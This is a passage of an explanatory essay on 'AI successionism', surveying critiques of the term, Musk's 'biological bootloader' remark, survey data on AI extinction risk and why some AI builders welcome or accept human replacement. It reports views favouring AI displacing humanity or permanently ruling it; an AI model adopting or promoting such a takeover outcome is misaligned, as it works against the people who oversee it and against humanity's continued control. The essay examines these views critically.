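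In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that the word "successionism" hides most of the problem, and objects to its use by both Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström, who had written about people who welcome the end of humanity. Torres writes that successionists want new AI systems to displace us, like an invasive species on an island. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that and hope to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. In Torres's view, both groups look forward to a future without our biological species, and readers who hear only about the first may wrongly think that nobody else in Silicon Valley does.

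Some members of the second group say ordinary humans could live alongside the new beings. Torres calls this totally implausible, because humans would be useless to such beings and would use up resources the beings wanted. Humans' treatment of the other great apes shows that the danger is real, but Torres's conclusion is too strong. People keep many things they have no use for, and a society can give its weaker members rights that stronger ones have to respect. Whether the successors would do so depends, again, on their values.

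The distinction between transformed humans and separately built AI matters for the argument from evolutionary history. Transformed humans would be our descendants, as we are the descendants of small mammals, while separately built AI would be more like a species arriving from another continent. But descent does not guarantee that anything we value would survive. In Bostrom's first scenario, minds that began as copies of people end up without consciousness.

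People's statements don't always make clear which view they hold. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, and that the AI researcher Gary Marcus found the post terrifying. But Musk had argued against Larry Page on this question in 2015, and he has said he founded his brain-implant company to help people merge with AI.

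### How many people want succession?

Nobody has good figures on how common this view is. Samuel calls it "not a fringe view" because people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium, but guests at an event about worthy successors are not a fair sample of their companies. Opinions varied even among the guests. A researcher from a large AI company told her he would accept the end of humanity because AI had learned from human writing, so in a sense our spirit would live on. A biologist preferred that humans merge with AI, and expected only a select group of people to survive the merger. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relies on a newspaper essay about a handful of prominent people, which is too little evidence to support its headline.

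The nearest thing to a proper survey of successionist views is a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The typical answer was 5 per cent, and IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance above 10 per cent. Asked separately how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. That wording treats extinction as bad by definition, so a successionist who welcomed it could not have said so.

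People who work on AI may also have a motive for finding succession attractive. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay about how such ideas spread, describes the strain of building something that you believe could kill everyone. People can relieve this strain by deciding that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good people to build it first. Less often, they decide that humanity is not worth much and that its replacement would be good. This may well explain why some people favor succession, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

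Others seem merely resigned. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects a benevolent machine to rule humanity permanently. He told her that this was "not my preferred outcome", but much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies. In a survey on whether people accept the end of human control, he would have been counted with Faggella.
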